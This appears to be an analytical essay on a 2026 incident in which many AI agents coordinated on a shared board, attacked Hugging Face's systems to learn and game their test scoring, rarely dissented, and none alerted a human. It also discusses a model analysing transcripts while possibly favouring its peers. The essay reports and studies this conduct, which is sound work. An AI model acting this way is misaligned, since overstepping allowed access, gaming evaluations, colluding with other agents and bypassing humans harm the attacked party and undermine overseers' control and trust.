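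Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved any of 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In the first message on the main board, an agent that had decided its task couldn't be done asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting.

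The agents soon divided the work among themselves. One agent with a large budget for its run took over the notes of an earlier agent with the same task and began assigning work to others. METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. Other agents took over as coordinators when the attack on Hugging Face began.

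The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait, post VETO to block a plan, or claim ownership of a resource. In one case, an agent's file disappeared and the agent didn't answer. A teammate looked up what the group had done in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file from a backup. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. Sometimes the agents followed the rules only as a formality. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes on a risky proposal, received none and went ahead. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one group had ignored repeated requests to pause.

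Later, one agent accidentally posted under another's name, and some agents began signing their messages cryptographically so others could check who wrote them. Economists expect traders to look for ways to establish identity when anyone can use any name. By 13 July at least 19 agents had published keys for this purpose, though METR found one agent that appeared to trust a signature without checking it.

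Dissent was rare and had little effect. METR found one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another carried on but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, a second agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied. But many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One explained that the task was impossible and its peers were already doing it. METR searched the transcripts and found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

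That argument from what peers were doing is familiar from research on people, where it is called social proof, and it was one of the principles that made GPT-4o mini more compliant. Sociologists would also have expected leaders, specialists and rules to appear in a group with a common problem and a way to communicate. But much of this would be useful to goal-seekers of any kind, since splitting up the work and avoiding collisions helps anyone with a large job.

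The agents' aims fit a general theory of goal-seekers quite well. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Sol classified 97 as interested in how the test was scored, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping their peers or the group. Agents could have several motives, and for about 60 the main one was learning about the scoring. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, but they agree with OpenAI's technical report, which calls the agents' actions a by-product of trying to solve the tests. There is no sign that the agents had a grievance against Hugging Face or hoped to escape replacement, as models in some single-agent tests seem to.

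The effort was also unnecessary. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce correct answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had found them. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so they could have submitted the answers and passed.

The volunteers are the hardest to explain with a theory of self-interested goal-seekers. These agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own attempt at the task, because the results would help others cheat. An agent that cared only about its own score should have left the risky experiments to others. Economists call this free-riding and expect a good deal of it from people too, but METR noticed none of this kind among the agents.

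Some of the agents that made these sacrifices had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left, or that had already seen their answer in a way they thought would disqualify them. One volunteer reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". But agents also shared discoveries that could not help with their own task, and described this in their reasoning as altruistic.

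OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication resulted from training in which agents work together on a single task, and a researcher there suggested to METR that such training could explain why agents accepted assignments from each other. If so, the best explanation is that the agents had learned to behave as members of a team and continued to do so in a team nobody had authorised, rather than that they acted from human altruism or rational self-interest. Knowing how OpenAI trained them would then have been more useful for predicting this than knowing how people behave in crowds.

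METR couldn't test these explanations because OpenAI had locked away the main model and the investigators couldn't run it again. A useful experiment would compare groups of agents that share a goal with groups whose members have different goals, and would vary whether the members ran on the same model. If agents volunteered as readily for strangers with a different goal as for agents that shared theirs, team training would be the likely cause.

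### A hundred copies, two opinions

If 700 people with different backgrounds had agreed that attacking Hugging Face was worthwhile, their agreement would have been some evidence that it was. Agreement among agents that are nearly all copies of one another is much weaker evidence.

Suppose *n* agents each estimate the value of the wholesaler's stock. Their errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the group's average estimate is

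variance of the average = (σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/*n*, so a larger group is always better. Otherwise, the group is only as accurate as a smaller number of independent agents:

equivalent independent agents = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For 100 agents whose errors correlate at 0.5, the equivalent number of independent agents is 100 / 50.5, or about two. If a single agent is typically wrong by $10,000, the average of 100 independent agents would be wrong by about $1,000, but the average of these 100 would be wrong by about $7,100. Adding more copies, even 10,000, hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is two here. If the wholesaler could lower the correlation to 0.05, perhaps by using models from several developers and giving them different documents, 100 agents would be equivalent to about 17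 independent ones.

Nobody has measured this correlation for the July agents, and 0.5 is only an illustration. But their false belief about the scorer is the kind of error the formula describes, since hundreds more agents joined the board without correcting it. Their shared network was probably only part of the reason the error persisted. The scorer ran only after an agent submitted its answer, which ended its run, so agents couldn't easily check the belief. They had also read each other's posts and the same paper about the test, and people who all trust the same newspaper can also share its mistakes.

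The formula applies to judgements but not to labour, since a hundred copies can still count a hundred shelves in the time one copy takes to count one. METR thinks the July agents reached some goals that no single agent of similar ability would have reached.

Similarity may have helped the agents work together. They often seemed to understand messages that contained too little context for an outsider, perhaps, METR suggests, because they were copies working on similar tasks. Two agents also invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and the second agent had apparently not seen the first one's mailbox. A group of copies may therefore communicate easily but have few original ideas.

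Agents that are copies of each other can also cooperate without communicating. Suppose an agent in the earlier prisoner's dilemma knows that its opponent is a copy that will make the same choice with probability *p*. If it treats its own choice as evidence of the copy's, it expects 3*p* points from cooperating and *p* + 5(1 − *p*) from defecting, so cooperating is better when *p* is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's. But two copies that reasoned this way could keep the price of water at $3 without emailing each other, and a regulator would find no agreement between them.

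The July agents trusted each other readily, as Hanson expected members of an em clan to. But he based this expectation on the human tendency to favour kin, while the agents' trust may have come from team training. The trust also extended beyond copies, since agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part too. Agents formed teams with what they called "exact duplicates", meaning agents with the same task.

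A clan would also have a longer history than a group of language-model agents. Copies of the accountant who spent ten years in different firms would learn different things and make different mistakes, so their errors should become less correlated. They would remember which of them had broken a promise, and the whole clan might suffer if one member cheated a customer. Language-model agents normally start each run from the same state, and most of the July group's coordinators disappeared on 12 July when their runs stopped.

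Hanson's worry about favouritism within clans has a closer parallel in the investigation itself. METR had too many transcripts to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although that model had taken part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. This could be favouritism, or the model might be just as credulous about any agent's transcript. Giving the same transcripts to another developer's model, and giving GPT-5.6 Sol transcripts of the other model's misconduct, would help to show which explanation is right.
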